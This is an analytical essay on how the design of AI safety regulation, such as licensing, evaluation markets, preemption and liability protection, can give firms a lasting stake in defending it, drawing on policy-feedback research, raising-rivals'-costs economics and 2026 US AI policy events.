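# How policy design shapes industry support for AI safety regimes

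## The question and the terms it needs

An AI safety regime is a set of binding rules, and the bodies that apply them, meant to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Governments build such regimes from policy instruments, such as a licence to release a model, a required audit, a duty to carry insurance, a tax credit or a condition in public contracts. A later legislature can repeal the law that created a regime, cut its agency's budget or loosen the rules clause by clause, so the regime needs political support for as long as the danger lasts.

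One claim about policy design is that legislators can win companies' support for AI safety rules, even though rules cost them money. If companies that act early would lose something on repeal, they will defend the rules for years. In the United States, industry support was still uncertain at the end of 2026. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI that December described AI executives who wanted governments to supervise their work, but found it unclear how much oversight their companies would accept. The accord that six of them had signed with President Donald Trump in September was voluntary.

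### Five steps, and what would refute them

The claim breaks into five steps, and each depends on the ones before it:

1. A regime's design decides which firms gain and which lose.
2. Firms that move early acquire a stake in the regime.
3. Firms with a stake spend political effort on it.
4. That effort lasts when governments, markets and technology change.
5. What the firms defend still reduces risk.

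Modest doubts about each step in a chain like this add up quickly. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 per cent.

Policy design covers choices such as who falls under the rules, what they must do and who checks them. In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave members of Congress a draft bill that shows how such choices affect companies differently. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the framework behind the bill would cover a company only if it trains very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. A start-up below both financial thresholds would have no obligations, while the outside evaluators the bill requires would gain customers. *Entity-Based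 Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also argues for rules that cover large developers. It rejects rules for particular models or uses, which would put the costs on different firms.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) argues formally that it matters which companies a standard binds. In its model, a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, the creator of a general-purpose technology chooses how safe and capable to make it, and specialists adapt it to particular uses. Weak standards that bind only the specialists can backfire, but appropriate standards for both the creator and the specialists can leave both better off than no regulation would. This result comes from a game-theoretic model, and real companies may behave differently. The claim that policy design changes firms' gains and losses would be false if, for example, compliance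 costs were trivial compared with the cost of computing power.

An early mover is a firm that invests in complying with a regime, or in supplying what it requires, before its rivals do and often before the law requires it. Its stake is the value it would lose from now on if the regime were ended or weakened. If W is its annual profit under the regime, N is its annual profit without it, and r is the discount rate, the stake is the sum over future years t of (W − N) / (1 + r)^t, with W and N measured in each year. The formula excludes money already spent. For example, if an evaluation company makes $20 million a year from required audits and would make $5 million if audits were optional, repeal would cost it $15 million a year, regardless of what it paid to enter the business. By contrast, a developer might have spent $50 million on a testing laboratory that it could close on repeal, saving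 $10 million a year with no loss of sales. Its stake would be negative, so it would have a reason to lobby for repeal even though it moved early. If most early movers are in that developer's position, the second step fails.

Political scientists have used a similar idea to explain climate politics. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes a struggle between owners of assets that speed up climate change, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. The key factor in their theory is how the value of those assets changes, now and in the future.

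Backing means political effort for a regime, from public statements to spending money and accepting costly enforcement. A company with a stake in a rule may still not back it, because it would pay the whole cost of its campaign while every other beneficiary shared the result. Each may therefore wait for the others. Silence from firms with large stakes would count against the third step. So would equal effort from firms with no stake, because something other than the stake would then explain the effort.

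Backing is durable if it survives a change of government, market position or technology. The reason to expect durable backing is policy feedback, the effect of an existing policy on later politics through the interests, resources and beliefs it creates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a related warning that early design choices can create "enduring path dependencies", though its examples come from the foundation of the internet rather than corporate lobbying. The fourth step would be refuted if backing disappeared when a new president opposed the regime, when the company fell behind its rivals, or when a new technique made its safety investments worthless. The AI record is still too short to show much, but a harder test is coming. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, so companies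 that called for rules when few seemed likely may soon have to respond to bills with a real chance of passing.

Even if all of this holds, the public could still be worse off. In regulatory capture, regulation comes to serve the regulated firms' interests against the public's. A firm can also profit by raising rivals' costs, which means supporting a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself, and it might defend such a rule for decades. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warns of "Bootlegger and Baptist" coalitions, in which profit-seeking companies and sincere public-interest groups want the same regulation for different reasons. The fifth step fails if companies protect the part of a regime that keeps competitors out while the testing becomes mere paperwork.

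### The parts of the industry

"Industry" includes companies with opposed interests. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), covers actors from chip manufacturers to end users, and a safety regime affects them in quite different ways.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, would carry most of the duties now under discussion, but they disagree with one another. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, compares what the two companies proposed to California's governor in October 2026. Anthropic would let the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a dangerous model's release, internal use or further development. OpenAI would have the law require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises.

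Smaller developers may fear a rule that they would welcome if it had a size threshold. Many of them, and some large developers, release open-weight models, publishing the parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that such developers often cannot monitor how people use their models. A duty to monitor users is therefore close to a ban for them, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers can comply at a running cost.

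Chip makers and cloud providers earn more when developers train and run more models, and export rules can close whole markets to them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has lobbied to open those markets. Lau and colleagues recount that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of effort by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Business users, such as a bank that builds a model into its customer service, face higher prices and later releases, and they have compliance costs of their own where the law regulates how models are used. They can also gain from a law that makes the model's developer responsible for testing.

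Evaluators and insurers would sell services that the regime requires. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports required audits for all frontier developers, WPXI reports. Requiring developers to carry insurance would bring insurers customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that this requirement might also raise frontier developers' expected profits, by averting an AI counterpart of the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the resulting loss of public trust. Some evaluators and insurers may also become institutional entrepreneurs, who invest resources in creating or changing rules and practices from which they expect to benefit.

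Investors own shares in many companies, and a rule that helps one of them may hurt ten others. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans. A supporting coalition, meaning the firms and groups that defend a policy even if their reasons differ, will therefore seldom include the whole industry, but a regime can survive without the whole industry's support.

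### Licensing and evaluation markets

Licensing forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, without prior government permission. The developer submits evidence, and the regulator grants permission, refuses it or attaches conditions. The United States came close to this in June 2026 without a licensing statute. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each customer. Fortune (2026) adds that Trump had signed an order that month for a voluntary framework, under which companies could give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days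 before broader release. A licence can give its holder a stake in the regime, because the holder may sell what others may not, but it also makes the holder dependent on the agency that issued it.

In an evaluation market, private evaluators compete to assess AI developers under government oversight. The government recognises these evaluators as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which check whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. It can withdraw recognition from an evaluator that does poor work. According to fathomai's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, this power to grant and withdraw recognition separates accredited oversight from industry self-regulation. Evaluators gain a stake in the regime almost automatically, since repeal would remove demand for their work. A developer gains one only if approval brings it something it values, such as customers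 or protection from lawsuits. Who pays the evaluators also matters a great deal, because an evaluator that depends on the developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's California proposal would pay evaluators from a common fund managed by the state.

### Grades of backing

A general call for rules is the form of backing that commits a company to the least, because nobody can compute the cost of complying with a rule that has no text. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk among those who sought more government oversight that September, over Trump's opposition. The same month, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules with evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A company can make such calls and still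 resist particular laws. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) quotes Amodei's argument, made in 2024 about a California bill, that the "nascency" of evaluation science was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early.

Endorsing a named bill commits a company to more, because the text contains duties and penalties, and the company looks foolish or dishonest if it later reverses itself. The endorsement may still cover only one clause, as OpenAI's did when it supported required audits in September 2026. A company may also endorse a federal bill for the sake of preemption, which means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so a company could back a bill like it mainly to escape stricter state laws.

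Political spending is harder to explain away, though it is not always clear whose money it is. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, from NDTV Profit, reports that Public First, a political group partly funded by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million in the 2026 midterms on candidates who favour stricter rules. Leading the Future, which wants light-touch federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to fund Leading the Future. Miller and colleagues put his and his wife's giving at $50 million, primarily to Republican campaigns, in the same year that OpenAI asked for binding rules. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports, citing the New York Times, that he backed out of a further $25 million gift in September.

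The highest level of support on the scale is acceptance of enforcement that delays a product. A company shows it by defending the government's power to stop its products after that power has hurt it; compliance alone does not qualify. Anthropic took its two models offline for all customers in June because the law obliged it to, and NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls the shutdown of nearly three weeks commercially costly. OpenAI also complied with the government's request, but said in the same announcement that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) goes some way towards defending the power. It disputes the order, yet says that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory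 process. Anthropic's later draft bill keeps such a power but makes it much harder to use than the one applied in June. According to Baker Botts' summary, only the Department of Commerce could act, only by persuading a federal judge, and only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a short list of causes.

The reason to weigh these grades differently comes from the theory of costly signals. An action is informative to the extent that firms with a stake take it more often than firms without one. Imagine that 90 per cent of firms with a stake would issue a general call for rules, and 80 per cent of firms without one would do so too, for the good press. An observer who began at even odds should move only to 53 per cent on hearing the call. If 40 per cent of the first group but 5 per cent of the second would accept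 a delayed product, seeing that acceptance should move the observer to 89 per cent. (The figures are invented; only the gap between them matters.)

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applies the same reasoning to governments. A pledge about AI is credible if backing down would hurt its maker politically, reputationally or financially. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) found in experiments that most kinds of signal gained credibility only when their costs were high, but that "reducible costs" worked even when low. The sender pays these costs up front and, in CSET's description, can offset them over time. An early mover's spending on test facilities may be a reducible cost if the regime later lets the firm earn it back, so a modest investment could reveal more than an emphatic statement.

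Public attention is likely to produce a lot of support that commits firms to little. *U.S. corporations' climate change strategies in response to foreign and domestic regulation* starts from the expectation that attention and uncertainty push firms towards low-commitment strategies and away from strategies that expose them to outside accountability. It finds that firms with experience of both domestic and foreign regulation were less likely to adopt emission reduction plans than firms with experience of only one.

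Even when a company spends heavily to support regulation, it may be acting from conviction rather than to protect a stake in the rule. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and someone who believes that might spend heavily on regulation even if they would lose nothing from its repeal. Telling the two motives apart requires observing whether a company that has lost its advantage under a rule keeps paying to defend it.

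## How a policy can create its own supporters

In 1935 the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider published *Politics, Pressures and the Tariff*, a study of how Congress set import duties. He observed that tariffs gave rise to industries that depended on them and became the "fighting legions" behind the policy. The losers adapted, ran out of means to fight, or went out of business. He suspected that nearly all policies worked like this to some degree, and concluded that "new policies create a new politics." *The Quest for Durability*, a chapter on why some climate policies last, opens with that quotation.

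The tariff Schattschneider studied strengthened its supporters and weakened its opponents. An AI safety law that created a hundred evaluation firms but left its opponents as rich and hostile as before would strengthen only its supporters.

### Resources and beliefs

Political scientists began studying the idea seriously in the 1980s. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) sorts their findings into two mechanisms. Resource and incentive effects come from what a policy provides, such as money, authority, access to officials or a reason to organise. Interpretive effects come from what people learn from a policy, including what they come to see as their own interests.

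The resource effects are easier to see. After Congress first made pensions for Union Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand still better ones. Sweden gave trade unions control of unemployment funds, so workers had a personal reason to join, and the unions grew powerful. Small differences in design can also decide who organises. In the 1930s Sweden supported farm prices without limiting production, which suited small farmers and helped bring them into an alliance with urban workers. American farm policy in the same decade mobilised affluent farmers, who had little interest in such an alliance and often worked against it.

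For interpretive effects, Pierson draws on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, who set two conditions for a public response to a policy. People must notice an outcome, and they must be able to trace it to something the government did. A manufacturer can see a tariff's effect on its profits, while a shopper who pays more for shoes rarely thinks of trade policy. An evaluation firm whose contracts cite an AI safety statute can likewise trace its revenue to the law. A bank that suffers fewer failures because its model passed an audit may think it just chose a good supplier. The public can't notice the main benefit of a safety regime, which is that a disaster doesn't happen.

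Making a policy more visible can backfire. NASA's supporters hoped that crewed shuttle flights would attract attention and strengthen support for the space programme. The flights did attract attention, so the loss of the shuttle Challenger badly damaged the agency's reputation. A regulator that advertises its approval of an AI model takes a similar risk.

### From enactment to defence

Suppose a new law requires an outside evaluation of every very large AI model. The law will create its own defenders only if firms invest because of it, then organise and fight for it.

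The first way a policy can create supporters is through investment. Pierson borrows from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions under which commitments reinforce themselves. First, fixed costs are high, as when an evaluator must build secure test facilities before earning anything. Second, practice makes the activity cheaper or better. Third, each participant gains when others do the same thing, as developers would if one test report satisfied every customer. Fourth, people try to back the option they expect others to back, which makes their expectations self-fulfilling.

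Whether a new law survives could depend on whether firms expect it to. A hypothetical evaluator must spend $30 million on a laboratory and would then earn $10 million a year for as long as the law lasts. If the law has a probability q of surviving each year, the evaluator's expected earnings, ignoring discounting, are $10 million × q / (1 − q). The laboratory is a good investment at q = 0.9, where expected earnings are $90 million, but not at q = 0.7, where they are about $23 million. The break-even point is q = 0.75. If each new laboratory also makes repeal less likely, firms can sustain the law by investing because they expect it to last, or leave it with few defenders by staying away because they don't.

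Organising the beneficiaries is harder, because each would like the others to pay for the lobbying. Groups often overcome this by selling members something each wants individually. The American Association of Retired Persons offered health insurance to older people whom public programmes covered badly, and it grew into a lobby for the elderly that Pierson calls unmatched elsewhere. An association of AI evaluators could likewise sell training or liability insurance.

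A law can also lead its opponents to organise. In the early 1970s Congress passed regulatory statutes that applied to many industries at once, which gave executives with little else in common a shared interest in resisting them. The Business Roundtable formed in this period, and the Chamber of Commerce revived. By analogy, a law that put duties on every business that uses AI would unite opponents across the economy. A law that covered only a few frontier developers would have fewer opponents, though they would be very well funded.

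In the last link, those who gain from a policy defend it. *The Quest for Durability* distinguishes a policy's effects from feedback. If a law enriches some firms, that is an effect. It becomes feedback only when those firms' efforts then help to keep, strengthen or change the law. Andrea Campbell traced the whole loop for Social Security, the American public pension. Pensions gave older people more money, they became more active in politics, and their organisations fought off cuts and pressed for better benefits. Tracing such a loop takes time. The chapter cites a rule of thumb that a study of policymaking should cover at least ten years, and no law on frontier AI is that old.

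### Why airline deregulation held and tax reform did not

Most of these examples are policies that lasted, which makes the chain look more reliable than it is. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows major American reforms after Congress passed them, including some that failed. He argues that lasting reforms destroy an existing "policy subsystem", meaning the agencies, committees and interest groups that used to run the field, and change the politics around it. Good administration is not enough to make a reform last, according to a summary of the book by the IBM Center for The Business of Government.

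Airline deregulation fits this account. The Civil Aeronautics Board used to decide which airlines could fly between American cities and what they could charge. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978 and closed the board at the end of 1984, so an airline that wanted its old protection back no longer had an agency to ask. Meanwhile, the industry rebuilt itself around open competition. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* describes changes since the Act in prices, route networks, market structure and service. Returning to the old system would have meant undoing those changes.

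The Tax Reform Act of 1986 also looked like a triumph, and *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform* (Mehrotra and Bayer, 2019) treats it as the natural benchmark for the durability of later tax laws. It lowered tax rates and paid for this by removing tax breaks. But Congress could still create new breaks, and the lobbies that wanted them were still in Washington. The Act benefited taxpayers in general, who had built nothing that depended on a simple tax code. Congress raised the top income tax rate from 28 per cent to 31 per cent in 1990 and to 39.6 per cent in 1993, and tax breaks gradually returned. Patashnik later compared the two laws in a chapter called "Why Some Reforms Last and Others Collapse".

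Reform of government purchasing in the 1990s falls between the two, and it may be the closest parallel to an AI evaluation market. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) reports Patashnik's mixed verdict. The reforms won over career officials, abolished a forum where losing bidders had contested information technology contracts, and gave new technology suppliers a reason to support them. But the old interest groups survived, and members of Congress kept much the same incentives. Patashnik regretted that the reforms, unlike airline deregulation, had not bankrupted the lawyers who made their living from bid protests.

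An AI safety regime cannot copy the airline case directly. Congress made airline deregulation last partly by removing a regulator, whereas a safety regime adds one, and nobody proposes to bankrupt AI developers. The nearest equivalent would be to change how developers make money. For instance, hospitals and banks might buy only evaluated models, and developers might plan their products around that demand. If evaluators prosper but developers keep selling what they sold before, the regime gains supporters without weakening its original opponents.

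### Policies that undermine themselves

Some policies lose support because of their own effects. In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which gave older Americans more protection against large medical bills and charged them for it. Many of the people it was meant to help were furious, and Congress repealed most of it after 16 months.

Policies can undermine themselves in at least three ways. First, organised groups can discover losses they did not foresee. A developer might endorse an evaluation law expecting each test to take two weeks, then turn against it when the tests take three months and a rival abroad releases first. Second, politicians can exploit voters' tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so withdrawing one popular AI service could hurt a regime more than ten little-noticed successes help it. Third, a better alternative may appear.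 If automated testing became cheap and trustworthy, a rule requiring months of work by human evaluators would look wasteful even if it had worked well until then.

Regulation is probably more exposed to this than the welfare programmes that much of the research covers. Pensions give concentrated benefits to people who know they receive them. Much climate regulation instead imposes concentrated costs on a few industries and spreads small, distant benefits across everyone. *The Quest for Durability* lists Canada, Australia, the United States, Spain and Germany among the countries whose governments have cut back climate policies. AI safety rules distribute costs and benefits in much the same way, unless they are designed to give some firms a concentrated benefit as well.

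The same policy can also create both supporters and opponents. Veterans defended Civil War pensions, but middle-class reformers came to see them as scandalous political patronage, and their distaste helped hold back federal social spending until the 1930s. Galvin and Thurston warn in *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that new policies do not automatically attract the investments or win over the opponents that would protect them. *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Jacobs and Mettler's study of public opinion on President Obama's health care law, likewise argues that feedback effects do not always occur and that other forces can offset them. Nobody knows how often feedback succeeds. Pierson's 1993 abstract for *When Effect Becomes Cause* described the research as "mostly anecdotal", and many later researchers chose to study policies that had already survived.

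### Designing for support on purpose

Legislators can try to plan for feedback. In a footnote, Pierson suggested that politicians would come to notice the political consequences of policies and might design new ones with those in mind. He later grew more doubtful. *The Quest for Durability* reports his view that it is next to impossible to design a policy that is both effective and durable, and that lasting policies usually become entrenched without anyone planning it. The chapter itself treats the question as open. Elected politicians face a further difficulty because the support may develop long after the next election. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, nonetheless want policy analysts to ask whether each proposal would strengthen or weaken its own support, because analysts who consider politics at all usually ask only whether a proposal can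 pass.

A designer can make a policy more rewarding to stay with or harder to leave. *The Quest for Durability* lists ways to do one or the other. Long-term targets signal to investors that the policy's direction will hold. Regular public reports make its benefits visible. Independent agencies take some decisions out of politicians' hands, and regulations can oblige firms to make large upfront investments. But firms obliged to invest may still favor repeal if it would let them save money by closing what they built.

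A policy can last without being effective. Some policies survive because they are too weak for anyone to bother opposing. Others "drift", meaning their text stays the same while circumstances change, until they no longer serve their purpose. A statute that covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power could drift badly if developers learned to build dangerous models with less. Its supporters might not object, since their contracts would continue.

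*The Quest for Durability* therefore explores designs that fix some parts of a policy and let others change, using monitoring, targets with deadlines and scheduled reviews. In an AI law, Congress could permanently require outside evaluation and leave the tests to an agency that must revise them every year. Evaluators would then have a reason to invest in skilled staff but no right to keep selling last year's test. This design creates uncertainty, because the agency could relax the tests as well as tighten them.

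### Experts who live from a policy tool

A policy can gain support from the people who develop and maintain it, as well as from companies. Voß and Simons (2014), in *Instrument Constituencies and the Supply Side of Policy Innovation*, studied who did this work for emissions trading, in which firms buy and sell permits to pollute, and called them an instrument constituency. Piross (2024), in *Instrument constituencies in the policy process*, describes the members as academics, bureaucrats, consultants and practitioners who share an interest in promoting a particular policy tool.

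Two promises attract them. The functional promise is that the tool will achieve a public goal, such as cleaner air. The structural promise is that it will create new positions for the people involved: a consultant gains clients, a professor gains a field, an official gains a unit to run. The members' work depends on the tool and also keeps it in use, so they need not agree about much else. Voß and Simons write in *Instrument Constituencies*, in a passage Hudson quotes, that the members are held together mainly by the way their work interlocks, not by shared conviction.

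Supporters can carry a policy tool from one problem to the next. Voß (2007), in *Innovation processes in governance*, followed emissions trading from American air pollution policy to European climate policy and found that it developed partly independently of the problems it was supposed to solve. Mann studied conservation trading, in which land developers offset the habitat they destroy by paying for habitat elsewhere, and found that its supporters had given it a political momentum of its own.

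Model evaluation could easily acquire a constituency like this. Researchers design the tests, private firms run them, lawyers write opinions on the results, and officials decide whom to accredit. If voters lost interest in catastrophic risk, the same people could offer audits for fraud, child safety or election interference, and much of the testing capacity would survive. That would help a regime last through a change of government. But these people would also earn a living from evaluations whether or not evaluations reduced the risk of disaster. Proposing a safety measure that works better and needs no evaluators, and seeing who supports it, is one way to find out what such a constituency values.

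### The race against a growing industry

So far the policy has come before its supporters, but the AI industry is growing while governments are still deciding what to do. Callander (2025) describes this as a race in *Regulating AI*, a chapter written for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. Policymakers learn what harm AI does mainly by watching people use it, and wide use requires a large industry. A large industry also has more political power, so by the time policymakers know which rules they need, companies may be able to block those rules.

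Callander traces an industry's political power to four things: how many votes the industry and its supply chain can deliver, how sympathetic the public finds it, how much money it has, and whether its supporters live where the electoral system makes votes count. Revenue therefore does not automatically bring political power. Still, the cryptocurrency industry shows how much money alone can achieve. Its largest firms turned their market value into donations, making the industry the biggest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle.

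In a simple version of the race, let *k* be the industry's size when policymakers have learned enough from it to write a good law, and *b* its size when it can block one. A good law can pass only if *k* is smaller than *b*. If learning and power depend only on size, slowing the industry's growth delays both moments without changing their order. To change the order, policymakers would have to lower *k*, for instance by requiring companies to disclose incidents, or raise *b*. Slower growth helps only to the extent that people can learn about harms without wide use, for instance in laboratories, and Callander thinks such learning is limited.

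His two remedies both raise *b*. One is to give authority over AI to an agency, ideally a new one, before the industry is strong, since Congress finds it hard to overturn an agency's decisions. He asks how different finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. The other is to shape the industry so that no firm has all the sources of political power, perhaps by keeping the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and public goodwill. These remedies are in tension with the hope that companies will defend a safety regime, because an arrangement that shields regulators from corporate pressure also shields them from the pressure of evaluators and cooperative developers.

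Politics also affects which technology wins. Callander argues that first movers in the market are also first movers in politics, and can lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later entrants imitate that approach so that the standards cannot shut them out, and other approaches go unexplored. These first movers are not necessarily the early movers of a safety regime, because a company can lead the market for years without preparing for any law, while an evaluator that has never trained a model can prepare for one.

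A regime enacted late starts at a disadvantage because the industry can by then block laws it dislikes. The laws that pass are likely to be ones that leading companies can accept, and their support may show only that the law burdens them little. Those companies' technical practices may also become the official standard. Pierson expects policies to shape interest groups most where few groups exist yet, and he notes that even a small early advantage tends to grow, so a late regime will probably do less to shape them. In American AI politics, the period when few groups exist may already be ending, to judge by what Public First and Leading the Future spent on the 2026 midterms. Their rivalry is a hopeful sign, though. Callander thinks policymakers do best when the industry is politically divided, since it cannot overwhelm them and its members have reasons to reveal what they know.

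### Feedback, lock-in and ordinary lobbying

Companies can keep doing what a law requires for reasons that have little to do with policy feedback. The standard example of technological lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. It persisted without any statute, although more efficient layouts existed, because the industry needed a common standard and QWERTY was already established. If every AI developer adopted the same testing software because it worked with everyone else's systems, they would keep using it after the law requiring testing was repealed. The software's maker would earn the same with or without the law, so even a dominant maker would have no stake in it.

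The two overlap when the law caused the commitments. In the American pension system, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Moving to private savings would force one generation to pay for both its parents' pensions and its own, and Pierson argues that this made large-scale privatisation unthinkable under President Reagan. Britain had no mature scheme of this kind, and Margaret Thatcher's government was able to shift pensions towards private provision. This kind of lock-in tends to keep supporters quiet, because they have no reason to campaign when nobody is proposing repeal. Silence from companies with large stakes is therefore weak evidence against feedback while a law is safe, but much stronger evidence once repeal is a real possibility.

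Ordinary lobbying starts from interests that a company already had. A developer that wanted federal rules before any existed, and spends as much on lobbying for them afterwards, fits that description. If policy feedback is occurring, the law should have changed what companies want or what they can afford to do about it, especially among the companies it affects most. If the law has a size threshold, a rough test would be to compare companies just above and just below it, before and after enactment. Few developers would be near the threshold, so the result would be unreliable. Evaluators might offer a better test, because there could be many more of them. If accredited firms fought repeal and similar firms that sold only voluntary testing did not, the law would be the most likely reason for the difference.

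## When a regulated firm gains from regulation

An evaluation company gains from a law that makes evaluation compulsory. A developer has to pay for the tests, but it may still defend the law if complying leaves it better off. This can happen if its rivals pay more to comply, if buyers trust an officially approved product, if one national rule replaces many, or if the law protects it from harsher rules or lawsuits. Rivals can eliminate the cost advantage by reducing their own compliance costs, but the other gains can last longer.

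### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a company can profit by raising its competitors' costs. Unlike selling at a loss to drive them out of the market, this doesn't require the company to lose money first. It also profits if the rivals stay in business, because they produce less and the price rises. A mandatory product standard, for instance, may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company that wanted it. In another example, an industry-wide wage agreement raised small firms' costs more than large firms' because the small firms relied more on labour.

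Their model has one dominant company, which sets the price, and many small rivals. A rule is profitable for the dominant company if it raises the price at which the company can sell its original output by more than it raises the company's average cost. That price rise is

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)η)),

where ΔMC is the increase in what it costs the rivals to make one more unit, ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price, η measures how strongly the rivals' output does, and σ is the dominant company's market share. Suppose ε is 0.5, η is 1 and the company has half the market. Then half of the rivals' extra cost ends up in the price, so their costs must rise by more than twice as much as the company's own. If the company has 90 per cent of the market, only a sixth ends up in the price. A company that already dominates its market may therefore gain little on each sale by burdening small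 competitors.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. When a firm gains from regulation, its customers usually pay for that gain through higher prices.

### A worked example

Suppose two companies sell the same product, which costs $6 a unit to make. At a price of p dollars, customers buy 250 − 5p thousand units a year. A new rule adds $1 to the early mover's unit cost and $3 to its rival's. Later the rival learns to comply for $1 as well. In this invented example, sales are in thousands of units and profits in thousands of dollars:

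| | Price | Early mover's sales | Early mover's profit | Rival's sales | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $10 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Rule costs the rival $3 | $12 | 110 | 550 | 80 | 240 |
| Rule costs the rival $1 | $11 | 97.5 | 390 | 97.5 | 390 |

The example assumes that the price rises by the average of the two companies' extra costs. It also assumes a market split between them instead of deriving it from a theory of competition.

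At first the rule raises the price by $2 and the early mover's unit cost by only $1. The early mover earns an extra $1 on each of the 100,000 units it already sold, and $5 on each of 10,000 additional units. Its profit rises by $150,000 a year while its rival's falls by $160,000, so it has a strong reason to defend the rule, even though the industry's total profit falls slightly. Once the rival catches up, the early mover would earn $10,000 a year more if the same rule were repealed.

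The assumption about prices favors the early mover. In the Cournot model, a standard account of competition between a few companies, each company chooses how much to produce and the price adjusts. With two companies and a straight demand line, the price rises by only a third of their combined extra costs, so the early mover gains only if the rule raises its rival's costs by more than twice as much as its own. An extra cost of $3 for the rival would still be enough, but $1.50 would not.

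Whether a firm gains also depends on the type of cost. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory focuses on variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. Suppose the rule instead cost the early mover $100,000 a year and its rival $300,000, regardless of sales. If both stayed in business and charged the same price as before, their profits would fall to $300,000 and $100,000, and both would want repeal. The early mover would gain only if the expense drove its rival out or kept a newcomer away.

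Evaluating an AI model before release costs about the same whether a thousand people or a million will use it. Much of the cost is therefore fixed, and a developer with more users has a lower cost per user. A requirement to evaluate models might give a leading developer a cost advantage worth defending, but mainly by reducing the number of developers, which is an awkward result for AI safety.

### Gains that do not require a weaker rival

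Buyers may stay away from a product if they can't judge its safety. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) reports that critics blame Europe's rules for discouraging investment, while others credit them with building trust in new technologies and even creating markets. In the worked example, suppose both companies comply for $1 a unit and official approval makes customers willing to pay $3 more. At a price of $11, customers would buy 210,000 units, compared with 195,000 without approval. Each company would earn $420,000, which is $20,000 more than without the rule. Both would lose from repeal, although neither has an advantage over the other. But if approval were worth only $1 to customers, the gain would just cover the cost of complying.

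A regulator's approval gives a company a stake in regulation only if buyers trust it more than a private certificate. Even then, every approved company shares the benefit, so each may leave the others to campaign for the law.

A single national rule can save a company money even if it is demanding. For example, if a developer pays $2 million a year in each of ten states for separate tests, and a federal law replaces these with one test costing $5 million a year, the developer saves $15 million a year, and repeal would bring the state tests back. The developer would save even more if Congress dropped the federal test but kept the ban on state rules. A company that supports a law for this reason may defend its preemption clause while letting Congress drop its safety duties. Congress could make that harder by writing the law so that states regain their powers if the federal duties lapse.

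Companies may also support a mild rule because they fear a harsher one. Major European companies received free permits in the early years of the European Union's carbon market, from 2005 to 2008. *Market responses to global governance* argues that companies under such lenient domestic rules can profit from international climate agreements that keep those rules in place. Similarly, an AI developer that expected $30 million a year in legal claims might gladly pay $10 million for tests if a law gave it protection from those claims in return. It would have less reason to support the law if courts began to reject such claims anyway. It might oppose both repeal of the law and stricter tests that gave it no more protection.

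### Money already spent is not a stake

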